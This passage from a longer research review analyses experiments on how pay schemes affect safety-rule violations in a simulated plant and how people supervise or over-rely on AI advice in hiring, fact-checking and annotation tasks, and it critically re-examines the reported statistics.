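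*When the Tension Is Rising* (Brandhorst and Kluge, 2021) describes a single target, the most that the safe procedure could produce, and reports no significant overall difference between the displays. The 166 engineering students broke the rule about 5.4 times with the loss display and 6.9 times with the gain display, the reverse of the prediction. This supports the suspicion that the target caused the earlier effect but doesn't prove it, because the studies differ in other ways. The result leaves little evidence that framing alone makes people trade safety for pay.

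### Reward, punishment and feedback

The experiment with the same 166 students also tested whether it is better to reward compliance or punish violations. Nine of the 36 weeks had an audit. Half of the students lost the week's pay if an audit caught them breaking the rule. The others lost nothing for a violation but received an extra €0.80 for each audit they passed.

Brandhorst and Kluge chose these amounts so that students would not earn more overall by breaking the rule. Under punishment, a student who always complied would earn €28.80, and one who always broke the rule would earn about €27. Under reward, both would earn €36. The students did not know how many audits there would be, so some may still have expected to earn more by breaking the rule.

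The students broke the rule 6.1 times on average, and reward and punishment made no significant difference. The power calculation had called for 360 participants, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. An employer might still prefer punishment to save money, since each fully compliant student earned €7.20 more under the reward scheme.

After an audit, some students learned only whether they had complied, while others saw each step they had taken, coloured according to whether its order and settings were right. Those who received the detailed feedback broke the rule an average of 7.5 times, compared with 4.7 for the rest, which was surprising because the detail should have helped them follow it. Nearly all of the difference came from students who also had the gain display. They averaged 10.1 violations with detailed feedback and 3.6 without it. Brandhorst and Kluge suggest that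 these students used the details to get better at producing more. The researchers found this combined effect only by searching the data afterwards, so it needs a new test.

They also describe perceived tension between work and safety as a strong driver of violations, but its correlation with violations was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in violations between people. Students rated the tension after running the plant, so those who had broken the rule may have rated it higher to justify themselves.

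### Three ways of paying the same money

*Incentive Schemes Increase Risky Behavior in a Safety-Critical Working Task* (Brandhorst and Kluge, 2022) is the most direct test of pay schemes. Fifty-nine engineering students took part for about five hours, with 36 chances to break the rule and nine audits. This time, half of the weekly €1.00 depended on output and half on following the safe procedure correctly. Students could earn the full amount for output without breaking the rule, and producing more earned them nothing extra.

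Under continuous pay, students kept what they earned each week. Under up-front pay, they received €50 at the start and had to return whatever they failed to earn. Under bonus pay, they received their earnings at the end, possibly with a bonus that raised the total to €50. Under the last two schemes, students who reached at least 90% of the best possible score on both output and safety kept the whole €50 or received the bonus. In the end, everyone received €50.

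| Pay scheme | Average violations out of 36 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Up-front | 3.33 | 4.68 |
| Bonus | 4.50 | 6.81 |

Both incentive schemes produced significantly more violations than continuous pay. Brandhorst and Kluge concluded that merely having an incentive scheme makes people take more risks, even when safety and productivity don't conflict.

The results are statistically fragile. The study had fewer than the 251 participants that the researchers' own calculation had recommended, and small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect. The published figures imply *p*-values of about 0.02 for bonus pay and 0.03 for up-front pay. Neither would pass a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

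A few people with many violations probably raised the averages. Given a mean of 4.50 and a standard deviation of 6.81, at least one student under bonus pay must have broken the rule 15 times or more. The mean and spread would be almost the same if four students had 18 violations each and 16 had about one each. In that case, the bonus group without those four would look much like the continuous group.

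Brandhorst and Kluge's *The Spectrum of Safety-Related Rule Violations* (2016) used earlier data from the plant to sort 152 participants by their decisions. About half mostly complied, some more competently than others. Another 29% broke the rule persistently, and the rest varied their behaviour. With about 20 people per pay scheme, chance could easily put two or three more persistent violators in one group than in another.

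Students broke the rule 1.17 more times under bonus pay than under up-front pay, but the margin of error was nearly four either way, so the comparison doesn't show which scheme leads to more violations. DFG's grant summary, *Behavior-Based Safety Management and the decrease of work-safety tension*, and the paper's formal hypothesis both predicted fewer violations when workers received the money in advance. But the paper's argument from prospect theory implies more violations, because repaying money feels like a loss.

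### Did breaking the rule pay?

In the 2022 experiment, students had no obvious financial reason to break the rule. Over the 36 weeks, full compliance earned €36.00 and constant violation earned €23.40. Under continuous pay, each violation therefore cost an average of 35 cents, so students who broke the rule were not successfully trading safety for pay. Each violation did save them three steps of work.

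The 90% criterion complicates this, however. A student who used the banned procedure still earned 40 of the 50 cents available for safety, or 80%. If the criterion used the same score, a student who did everything else perfectly could break the rule in half of the weeks and still average 90%. If audited violations counted as zero, the limit would be about nine weeks of violations. Within that limit, violations did not reduce the final payment, which would be €50 whatever the audits had deducted. The banned procedure was also faster, which left more time to reach the output target.

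The incentive schemes may have raised violations by removing the penalty for occasional ones, not by making people more inclined to take risks. That would be a useful warning about thresholds, but it differs from Brandhorst and Kluge's conclusion. However, it isn't clear that the students understood the rules well enough to exploit them. One of the journal's reviewers struggled to follow the pay conditions in the manuscript.

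Comparing the experiments gives a rough idea of how much the money mattered. The middle column shows how much more or less a skilled operator would have earned by breaking the rule every week instead of never breaking it.

| Experiment | Effect on pay of always breaking the rule | Share of weeks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| von der Heyde, audit odds | +€0.20 | 37% |
| von der Heyde, audit timing | +€3.20 | 25% |
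| Brandhorst and Kluge (2021), punishment or reward | −€1.80 or €0 | 17% |
| Brandhorst and Kluge (2022), continuous pay | −€12.60 | 2% |

Violations almost disappeared where they clearly cost money, but they were not most common where they paid best. Students didn't know how many audits to expect and weren't randomly assigned to experiments, so the table can't reliably show how much money it takes for people to abandon a safety rule. Finding that amount would require varying the 20-cent amount within a single experiment while keeping the audits the same.

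## Recruiters paid for accuracy while using AI of different quality

Dell'Acqua paid all the recruiters in his experiment by the same rule, with more money for accurate decisions, and varied the quality of the AI they used. He wanted to know whether a better AI would make them so careless that their decisions got worse.

### The hiring task

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for one hour each at their own hourly rate, which averaged $40.25, and paid them a bonus of up to $20 that rose with accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, deciding one at a time whether the candidate was good enough at math to interview. The right answers came from the candidates' scores on a numeracy test in an OECD survey.

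One group had a perfect AI, one had none, and the other two had AIs that were right about 85% and 75% of the time. The 85% AI was the best algorithm that about 400 software engineers had produced in an earlier study, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones.

Recruiters judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with whatever AI they had. After each of these 12 decisions, they learned whether they had been right. The remaining 32 decisions counted towards the results, and recruiters got no feedback on them. Dell'Acqua left out 19 people who failed an attention check.

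Dell'Acqua measured effort by the time recruiters spent and by their clicks on buttons that revealed sections of the CV.

The bonus gave recruiters a reason to check the AI's recommendations, but they had no other paid task. Without AI, they spent about 20 seconds on each application. At that pace, all 44 would take about 15 minutes of the paid hour, so a recruiter who skipped checks mostly gained free time.

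### Why a better AI could lead to worse decisions

In Dell'Acqua's model, the AI sends a signal about a candidate, and *P* is the probability that the candidate is good given that signal. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, who can pay an effort cost *C* to be certain of making one. A recruiter who saves the effort follows the AI and is wrong with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is smaller. Effort is worthwhile only when

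*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*.

This is the earlier checking rule for a check that always works and an error that costs 1.

A more precise AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1. It makes fewer mistakes, but the recruiter also checks less and catches a smaller share of them. The signal *s* lies between 0 and 1, and a number *a* sets its precision. If half of the candidates are good,

*P* = *s*^(*a*−1) / [*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)].

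At *a* = 1 the signal is useless and *P* is always one half, so the recruiter checks every application and gets them all right. As *a* grows without limit, the AI becomes perfect and the recruiter doesn't need to check. Some errors get through when *a* is between these extremes.

The AI alone is right with probability 1 − (½)^*a*, so *a* is 2 for the 75% AI and about 2.74 for the 85% AI. If *C* is 0.1, a recruiter with the 75% AI checks 80% of applications and gets 99.0% right. With the 85% AI, the same recruiter checks 49% and gets 98.4% right. If checking costs more, the better AI can increase joint accuracy, as it does at *C* = 0.3, from 91% to 93%.

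The recruiter in this model is right to check less with the better AI. At *C* = 0.1, accuracy minus the cost of effort rises from 0.91 to about 0.94. Only an employer who cares about accuracy and ignores the recruiter's effort is worse off. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* also counts the saved effort as a benefit, because workers in its model use the time to complete more projects. There, a better AI reduces total output only if workers overrate it.

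Dell'Acqua also proves that people who underrate the AI make more accurate decisions. This follows from his assumption that checking always gives the right answer, which he acknowledges is a simplification. Under the same assumption, a person with an AI can never do worse than the AI alone, because the person either follows the AI or checks and gets the right answer.

### What the recruiters did

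The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| AI | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters | Agreement with AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| About 75% accurate | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| About 85% accurate | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

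Recruiters with the 75% AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, but the difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for the better AI to a 4-point advantage for the worse one.

The evidence for Dell'Acqua's conclusion comes mainly from a second accuracy score that also counts recruiters' stated confidence. The score runs from 1 (wrong with extreme confidence) to 10 (right with extreme confidence). Recruiters averaged 7.37 with the 75% AI and 7.16 with the 85% AI, a borderline significant difference (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). Turning one decision in a hundred from wrong to right can raise the average by at most 0.09, so more than half of the 0.21 gap must come from confidence. Recruiters with the worse AI may have had a better sense of when they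 were right, which is useful, but they were hardly right more often. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) calls the results "clear and striking", which overstates the accuracy results.

The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. But recruiters with the 85% AI took nearly as long as those with no AI, and the 1.4-second gap could easily be due to chance. So the better AI did not noticeably make recruiters put in less effort. The worse AI made recruiters slower than having no AI, which the model does not predict, because in the model even a mediocre AI saves some effort.

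Recruiters in every group opened about eight sections per application, so those with the 75% AI seem to have looked up the same information and spent longer thinking about it. They may have been weighing the evidence carefully, or puzzling over recommendations that contradicted their own view. Extra time does not always mean better work. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that, in a different task with an 85% accurate AI, each additional ten seconds on a first answer was associated with 2.2 percentage points lower accuracy.

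The agreement rate for the 75% AI is hard to interpret. Recruiters agreed with it in only 53% of cases. People who ignored the AI and were right 75.4% of the time would agree with it in about 63% of cases, if their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes. If the 53% is a simple rate of agreement, recruiters overrode about 95% of the AI's errors, which seems far too many for people who got 72% right on their own.

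### The role of experience

Dell'Acqua concluded that the benefit of the worse AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who said they had considerable recruiting experience, the 75% AI raised the 10-point score by 0.29 over having no AI. Among the rest, it raised the score by 0.12. The difference between those effects has a margin of error of about 0.6, so the experiment can't show that experience mattered. The extra time spent with the 75% AI was also similar, at 11 seconds for the experienced recruiters and 9 for the rest. Recruiters rated their own experience after finishing the task, so their answers may have depended on how it had gone.

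Experienced recruiters gained 11 points of accuracy from the perfect AI, compared with 17 for inexperienced ones. This fits Dell'Acqua's view that experts are more inclined to follow their own judgment, which can only lower accuracy when the AI is always right. Here too, chance could explain the difference.

He also reports that recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it better. Yet their accuracy advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second. They did get faster, and the extra time they took fell from about 12 seconds to 8.

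### What the AI would have scored alone

Collins (2024) objected in *Human-AI collaboration* that the experiment gives little reason to want more alert recruiters. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did no better than the AI alone. Those with the 85% accurate AI did about 11 percentage points worse than the AI alone, and even those with a perfect AI got 15% of applications wrong. Collins concluded that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

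The model can't explain this result, because people in it never do worse than their AI. The recruiters' main problem was trusting the AI too little and overruling correct recommendations. For yes-or-no decisions, the agreement and accuracy rates determine how often they did so. Out of every 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% AI rejected its recommendation about 26 times, correcting about eight errors and introducing about 18. They accepted its other seven errors, some of which may count as overreliance. These numbers are approximate because they combine regression estimates with the AI's rounded accuracy.

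Similar results are common. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23 on a scale close to *d*). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54, and when the person was better, adding the AI raised it by 0.46. However, in the experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), some workers exceeded the AI's 85% accuracy with its help, though none matched it alone.

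Collins also questioned what had caused the difference in time. The instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as performing "well" and making "some". The recruiters may have responded to those words rather than to the percentages. They probably learned little about the AI's accuracy from practice, since the better AI would be right on about seven of the eight practice applications and the worse one on six. Collins expected the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication but was more optimistic about the difference in time. Describing both AIs in the same words, apart from the percentage, would help show whether the wording caused the difference in time.

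Firms may still want to keep recruiters involved because, as Dell'Acqua points out, candidates can tailor their CVs to get past an algorithm, and a person might notice. But his experiment included no such candidates and told recruiters to consider only math ability, so they had little chance to contribute anything the AI lacked.

### Was less effort a mistake?

As a rough benchmark, suppose the bonus rose in proportion to the share of the 32 applications judged correctly, so that each correct decision was worth 62.5 cents. Ten extra seconds of a recruiter's time cost about 11 cents at the average hourly rate, so they would be worth the money only if they raised the chance of a correct decision by about 18 percentage points. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer than those without AI and were 3 points more accurate, and some of that gain presumably came from the AI's advice.

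If recruiters with the 85% AI had accepted every recommendation, they would on average have judged about 27 of the 32 applications correctly instead of 24 and earned about $2 more. They would also have saved ten minutes, worth nearly $7 at their usual rate. By this standard, they put in too much effort. Checking would have made sense if they could tell when the AI was wrong, but they mostly couldn't.

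But the recruiters also had motives other than the bonus. Many said their main goal was to satisfy the client, and the job advertisement mentioned possible future work. They may also have worried about how clicking "accept" 32 times would look. They could therefore have had good reasons to spend more time than the bonus justified, but not to replace good recommendations with worse judgements.

### Reduced effort or mistaken beliefs?

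Dell'Acqua's data can't show why recruiters overruled the AI so often. They may have underestimated the AI's accuracy or overestimated their own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) separated these two errors from the effect of reduced effort.

The researchers recruited 1,501 people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and could look things up. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate participants had a better chance of winning an extra $20.

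Overall, people got 73.5% right, about the same as the AI would have scored alone (73.3%). But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, and so was no help, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

The researchers measured effort by time spent, clicks on a link to a Google search, and participants' reports of whether they had used outside sources. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%, as the checking rule recommends, but they still lost accuracy by overruling the AI.

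Even where people could help most, the reward was small. Raising accuracy from 50% to 62% took more than 45 seconds of work per statement and earned about 4 cents for each, not counting the chance of winning $20. As in the hiring experiment, participants had no second paid task, although online workers can finish early and look for other studies.

In a second stage with about 2,000 people, participants saw the AI's probability for some statements but not for others. Seeing it reduced the three measures of effort by roughly a tenth and raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. The drop in effort is similar to the one in Dell'Acqua's experiment, where the 85% AI cut time by only about 7% compared with having no AI. Agarwal and colleagues describe their drop as small because they compare it with Dell'Acqua's figure of nearly 40%, which is the difference between the two imperfect AIs.

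To separate effort from beliefs, the researchers first estimated how good people's own information was at each level of effort, using the answers people gave without the AI's help. They then estimated how good that information would be when people saw the AI's probability and put in less effort. Finally, they compared people's actual answers with the best possible combination of their own information and the AI's.

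Reduced effort lowered the chance that people's own information pointed to the right answer by about 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero, but by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated very likely false. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

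In a simpler version of the analysis, where the right weight is roughly 1, people gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and the AI's information a weight of 0.8. Many were certain but wrong, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. It assumes that everyone combines information in the same way and that time, clicks and reported use of sources capture all relevant effort. It would not detect lower effort from someone who skimmed a search result but spent the usual amount of time on it.

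Radiologists made the opposite error in earlier work by Agarwal, Moehring and others. They gave their own judgement roughly the right weight, 0.87, but gave the AI only 0.26. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice and overrate themselves. If so, Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have behaved more like the radiologists, but his experiment did not test this.

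Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign that a more precise AI would reduce joint accuracy. They used their results to predict what would happen if people saw probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model from mid-2026, with internet access. On a sample of 5,000 statements, people's accuracy would rise from 74.1% with GPT-4o to 83.0% with Sol. But Sol alone would score 86.4%, so letting people overrule it would lower accuracy by 3.4 points. The best arrangement would have people decide only the 13.9% of statements on which Sol was least certain, and would score 86.7%. The prediction assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it comes from. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than its score, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

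## Changing what people are paid for when they check AI output

Agarwal and colleagues, like Dell'Acqua, paid everyone by the same rule, so their experiments can't show how pay affects supervision. Other researchers randomise the payment rule. Most of them reward accuracy, but Holstein and colleagues argue that this can encourage overreliance.

### Why accuracy pay can favour the AI

In the experiment, 180 people classified distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the label with a click, or go to another screen and choose a category themselves. They had five minutes for 30 photographs, so choosing for themselves used up time they might need for later photographs.

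Let *A* be the chance that the AI is right, *H* the chance that the person would be right, *g* the pay for a correct answer, and *c* the time and effort that deciding alone costs. Accepting the label earns *A* × *g* on average, while deciding alone earns *H* × *g* − *c*. Accepting therefore pays better when

*A* > *H* − *c*/*g*.

The standard rule paid 6p per correct answer. If a person values the effort of deciding alone at 1p and would be right 80% of the time, they do better by following an AI that is right only 65% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer earns 3.9p on average, while deciding alone earns 3.8p after subtracting the effort. This is overreliance, but it isn't a mistake on the participant's part. A penalty for wrong answers would reduce the incentive to over-rely, because it raises the value of being right while the effort stays the same.

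Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers that people reach by themselves. The bonus should equal *c*/*H*, or 1.25p in this example, to cancel the temptation exactly. They tested two versions, both of which paid 3p for any correct answer. The fixed bonus added 3p if the participant had chosen to decide alone. The targeted bonus added 6p if the participant had done so on an image where the AI had low confidence. The most anyone could earn was £1.80 under all three rules.

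In the example, the fixed bonus is far too large. Deciding alone earns 3.8p after subtracting the cost of effort, while accepting the label of even a perfect AI earns only 3p. The targeted bonus avoids this problem on images where the AI is confident, but it encourages too much reliance on the AI there. A correct answer is worth only 3p on those images, so saving the same 1p of effort makes it worthwhile to follow an AI that is up to 33 percentage points less accurate than the person, compared with 17 under the standard rule.

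### What the two bonuses changed

Each group had 60 people. The researchers chose ten images on which people usually beat the AI, ten on which the AI usually beats people, and ten on which the two do about equally well.

| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI labels accepted where people are better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
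| AI labels accepted where the AI is better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people are better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI is better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The second row is the best guide to overreliance, which fell by about 7 percentage points with the fixed bonus and 9 with the targeted one. The much larger falls in the first row come mostly from images where accepting the label was reasonable. They also depend on a weighting method that gives more weight to participants who behaved consistently. A simple average over the three kinds of image gives acceptance rates of about 48%, 21% and 33%.

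Participants could still use the AI's label without formally accepting it. They could choose to decide alone, enter the label the AI had just shown, and collect the bonus. One wrote that even when the AI was right, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus." The rate of choosing to decide alone and then giving the AI's answer was 17% under standard pay, 45% with the fixed bonus and 32% with the targeted one. Some of these answers were honest agreement, since participants had no reason to pretend under standard pay. But copying may help explain why accuracy rose on the images where the AI was better, even though participants accepted far fewer of its labels.

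Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus improved accuracy, that the fixed bonus reduced it, and that both effects were highly significant. Those claims look too strong. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one percentage point (*d* = 0.09). A comparison of two groups of 60 can't reliably detect a difference that small, and the published test statistic would fit groups of roughly 6,000. The analysis seems to have counted weights as extra observations. Even the gain of 7 points where people were better (*d* = 0.25) could be due to chance in groups of this size. The fall in accepted labels is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this error.

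The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly by adding to their mental workload. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person under standard pay, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. An employer who wanted the most correct labels in five minutes would have had no reason to prefer the targeted bonus.

The time limit makes this design fairly close to a choice between supervising and earning. However, participants who decided alone were redoing the AI's work. Most also had time for more than 23 of the 30 images, so a slow decision often cost them little.

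### Making it harder to reject a suggestion

An employer can also change checkers' incentives without changing their pay, by making one of the possible answers take more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online annotators, people who label data for training or testing AI systems. Each annotator saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the annotators only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

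As predicted, annotators who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Accuracy did not differ in a regression that controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics. Beck and colleagues describe the result as reduced engagement. It looks more like a higher threshold for objecting, similar to the threshold shifts in the alarm experiments. Some annotators may also have looked for the right value and found that the AI's figure was already correct.

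Whether the extra typing does harm therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong figure in the final dataset is much worse than an unnecessary objection, an employer should make objecting as easy as possible. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them.

They also offered a randomly chosen half of the annotators a 75p bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or the number of corrections. Its average value was only 7.5p per person, on top of £1.95 for the task. At the speed people worked, that would pay for less than half a minute of their time, and the bonus gave annotators who didn't expect to reach the top 10% no reason to try harder.

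A larger bonus might not have helped much either, because looking longer at a table wouldn't give annotators knowledge they lacked. They caught 82% of errors in which digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the definitions in the instructions. On another table, the suggestion was right but seemed wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of accounting for electricity emissions, and only 21% judged it correctly.

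The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the annotators and all right for the rest, but this made no difference to how people handled the remaining seven. In the control-room experiments, early failures had made people more careful. Those failures were hard to miss once the repair didn't work, whereas an annotator who overlooked the early errors had nothing to learn from. Annotators who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier let fewer errors through, though other differences between sceptics and the rest may have contributed. The survey predicted performance better than the older complacency questionnaires had.

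### Bonuses for reaching an accuracy target

A bonus is easier to earn if it depends on a fixed target instead of a contest. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 annotators to judge from 100 photographs whether building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. One group received precise rules about steps, kerbs and handrails, another received less complete rules, and a third was asked only whether a wheelchair user could get in without help. Within each group, half could earn £3 on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

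The bonus increased the time people spent on each image from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds and raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%. The accuracy gain was clearly significant only among annotators with precise rules, who reached 86.7% with the bonus. As with the emissions tables, effort helped more when people knew what to look for. Precise rules raised accuracy much more than the bonus did, by about 11 percentage points compared with the vague instruction.

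The extra effort also raised the annotators' expected bonus by more than their extra time was worth. Someone who is right 78% of the time has about a 62% chance of getting eight or more out of ten, and at 80% the chance rises to about 68%, which adds 18p to their expected bonus. The extra time came to just over a minute for the whole task, worth about 8p at the hourly rate of £4.50 quoted in the instructions.

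But these annotators labelled the photographs from scratch, with no AI output to check. The experiment therefore shows that a bonus can lead people to judge more carefully, but not whether it leads them to supervise more.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a target bonus on a task much closer to supervision. The Google DeepMind team had people fact-check sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot, searching the web as needed. Some worked alone, and others saw the output of a second AI system that had researched the same sentence. In the bonus version, anyone who made at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right received an extra payment equal to their hourly rate, which was much larger than the other incentives in this section.

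The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checking AI had little confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

| Help from the fact-checking AI | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Neither difference was significant, and the bonus didn't help people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts either. It also slowed everyone down. With the bonus, accuracy among people working alone rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, which were also harder for people. That result was only just significant (*p* = 0.049), and it was one of many comparisons.

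More importantly for supervision, the bonus did not stop people from following the AI's wrong verdicts. When the AI was wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdict cut the odds of a correct answer by about half without the bonus and by about two thirds with it, compared with working alone. The drop was larger with the bonus mostly because people working alone did better when offered it, but there is no sign that the money made anyone more resistant to a persuasive mistake.

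The payment rule may have rewarded slowness more than accuracy. People typically completed about 14 ratings in an hour. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about a 16% chance of getting at least 80% of 14 ratings right, but a 42% chance of doing so with six. If raters noticed this, their best strategy was to rate fewer sentences. Another weakness of the comparison is that the assisted groups with a bonus took part a week after those without one.

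Jain and colleagues point out that their finding conflicts with an earlier one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. In one of them, pay affected overreliance. The results may differ because anyone willing to trace a path through a maze can tell whether the AI is right, while a fact-checker can search for several minutes and still be unsure. The final maze study adapted a method for measuring how much money people will give up to avoid mental effort. Its results supported the view that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against its benefit.

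In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), people used AI advice more appropriately when they started with a potential bonus and lost part of it for each wrong answer. This scheme tied pay to performance but also framed it as a loss, so money alone may not explain the improvement.

### When better pay means more reliance

If people underuse good advice from an AI, paying them for accuracy should make them rely on it more. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026) studied this with almost 1,500 participants who estimated prices. Some received fixed pay, some earned more for better estimates, and others competed in a tournament. Both kinds of performance pay increased reliance on the algorithm compared with fixed pay.

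Experiments from 1986 and 1990 had suggested the opposite. According to Greiner and colleagues, financial incentives in those experiments seemed to make people work harder at their own estimates when they would have done better to follow the algorithm. The new result comes from a large sample and makes more economic sense, at least if participants believed the algorithm was good.

A change in reliance doesn't measure supervision, because participants who moved closer to the algorithm may have checked it carefully and found it convincing, or they may have just copied it. Holstein and colleagues' bonus pushed people away from the AI because it paid them to decide alone. A plain reward for accuracy should move people toward the answer they expect to be right, whether or not it is the AI's.

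### Paying people to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) showed in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that that expectation can be badly wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animation, and chose questions that the AI nearly always answered wrongly. Participants could always decline to answer.

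Three of the experiments varied access to AI advice and whether money was at stake. With money at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing. In the first experiment, the researchers explained the payment rules once at the start. In the second, they repeated the rules with every question and stopped asking people how confident they were. The third was like the second, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table shows how often participants declined to answer and how often they answered correctly, as shares of all questions.

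| Experiment and AI access | Declined, no money at stake | Declined, money at stake | Correct, no money at stake | Correct, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments explained once, no AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Payments explained once, AI on request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Reminders, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Reminders, AI on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Reminders, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
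| Reminders, AI shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

In the first of these experiments, money did not significantly increase the share of people's answers that were "I don't know", with or without AI. In the experiment with reminders and AI on request, money significantly increased that share by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the increase was significant only with AI. The results without AI are more consistent than the significance tests suggest, since all three are increases and together imply a rise of about 6 points, give or take 4. The reminders may explain the different results in the AI groups, but the experiments did not randomise them separately from the confidence questions.

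Money also made people consult the AI less often. The average number of questions on which they requested its help fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in the first experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the second. Accuracy rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three AI groups but stayed well below that of people without AI.

Under this payment rule, declining a question costs nothing, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. With reminders and AI on request, people got 16% of all questions right and 76% wrong, which amounts to a loss of 36 cents over the six questions. Without AI, they got 27% right and 32% wrong, a loss of about 3 cents.

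The financial stakes may have worked as intended on participants who were misinformed about the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on it can't have been sensible delegation because it was unreliable, but participants didn't know that. Those with access to AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If they took that as their chance of being right, answering was the profitable choice. Their belief wasn't absurd, since some newer models often answered most of these questions correctly.

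Participants in this experiment have no way to verify an answer and no competing work. The experiment measures whether people will hold back when they have doubts, which is only the last step of supervision.

### Putting a price on a fact-check

In an experiment by Joy Buchanan and Will Hickman, people earned a bonus for correctly judging whether a paragraph contained errors. Participants who were unsure could pay for a fact-check, which guaranteed a smaller bonus. Buchanan describes the experiment on the blog Economist Writing Every Day.

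If the full bonus is *B* and the check costs *k*, a participant who is right with probability *q* should buy it when

*q* < 1 − *k*/*B*.

If a correct answer earns a $1 bonus and a check costs 20 cents, participants maximize their expected earnings by buying the check only when they are less than 80% sure of their answer. Researchers can therefore infer something about a participant's confidence from each purchase, although people who dislike risk will pay for certainty even when they are more than 80% sure.

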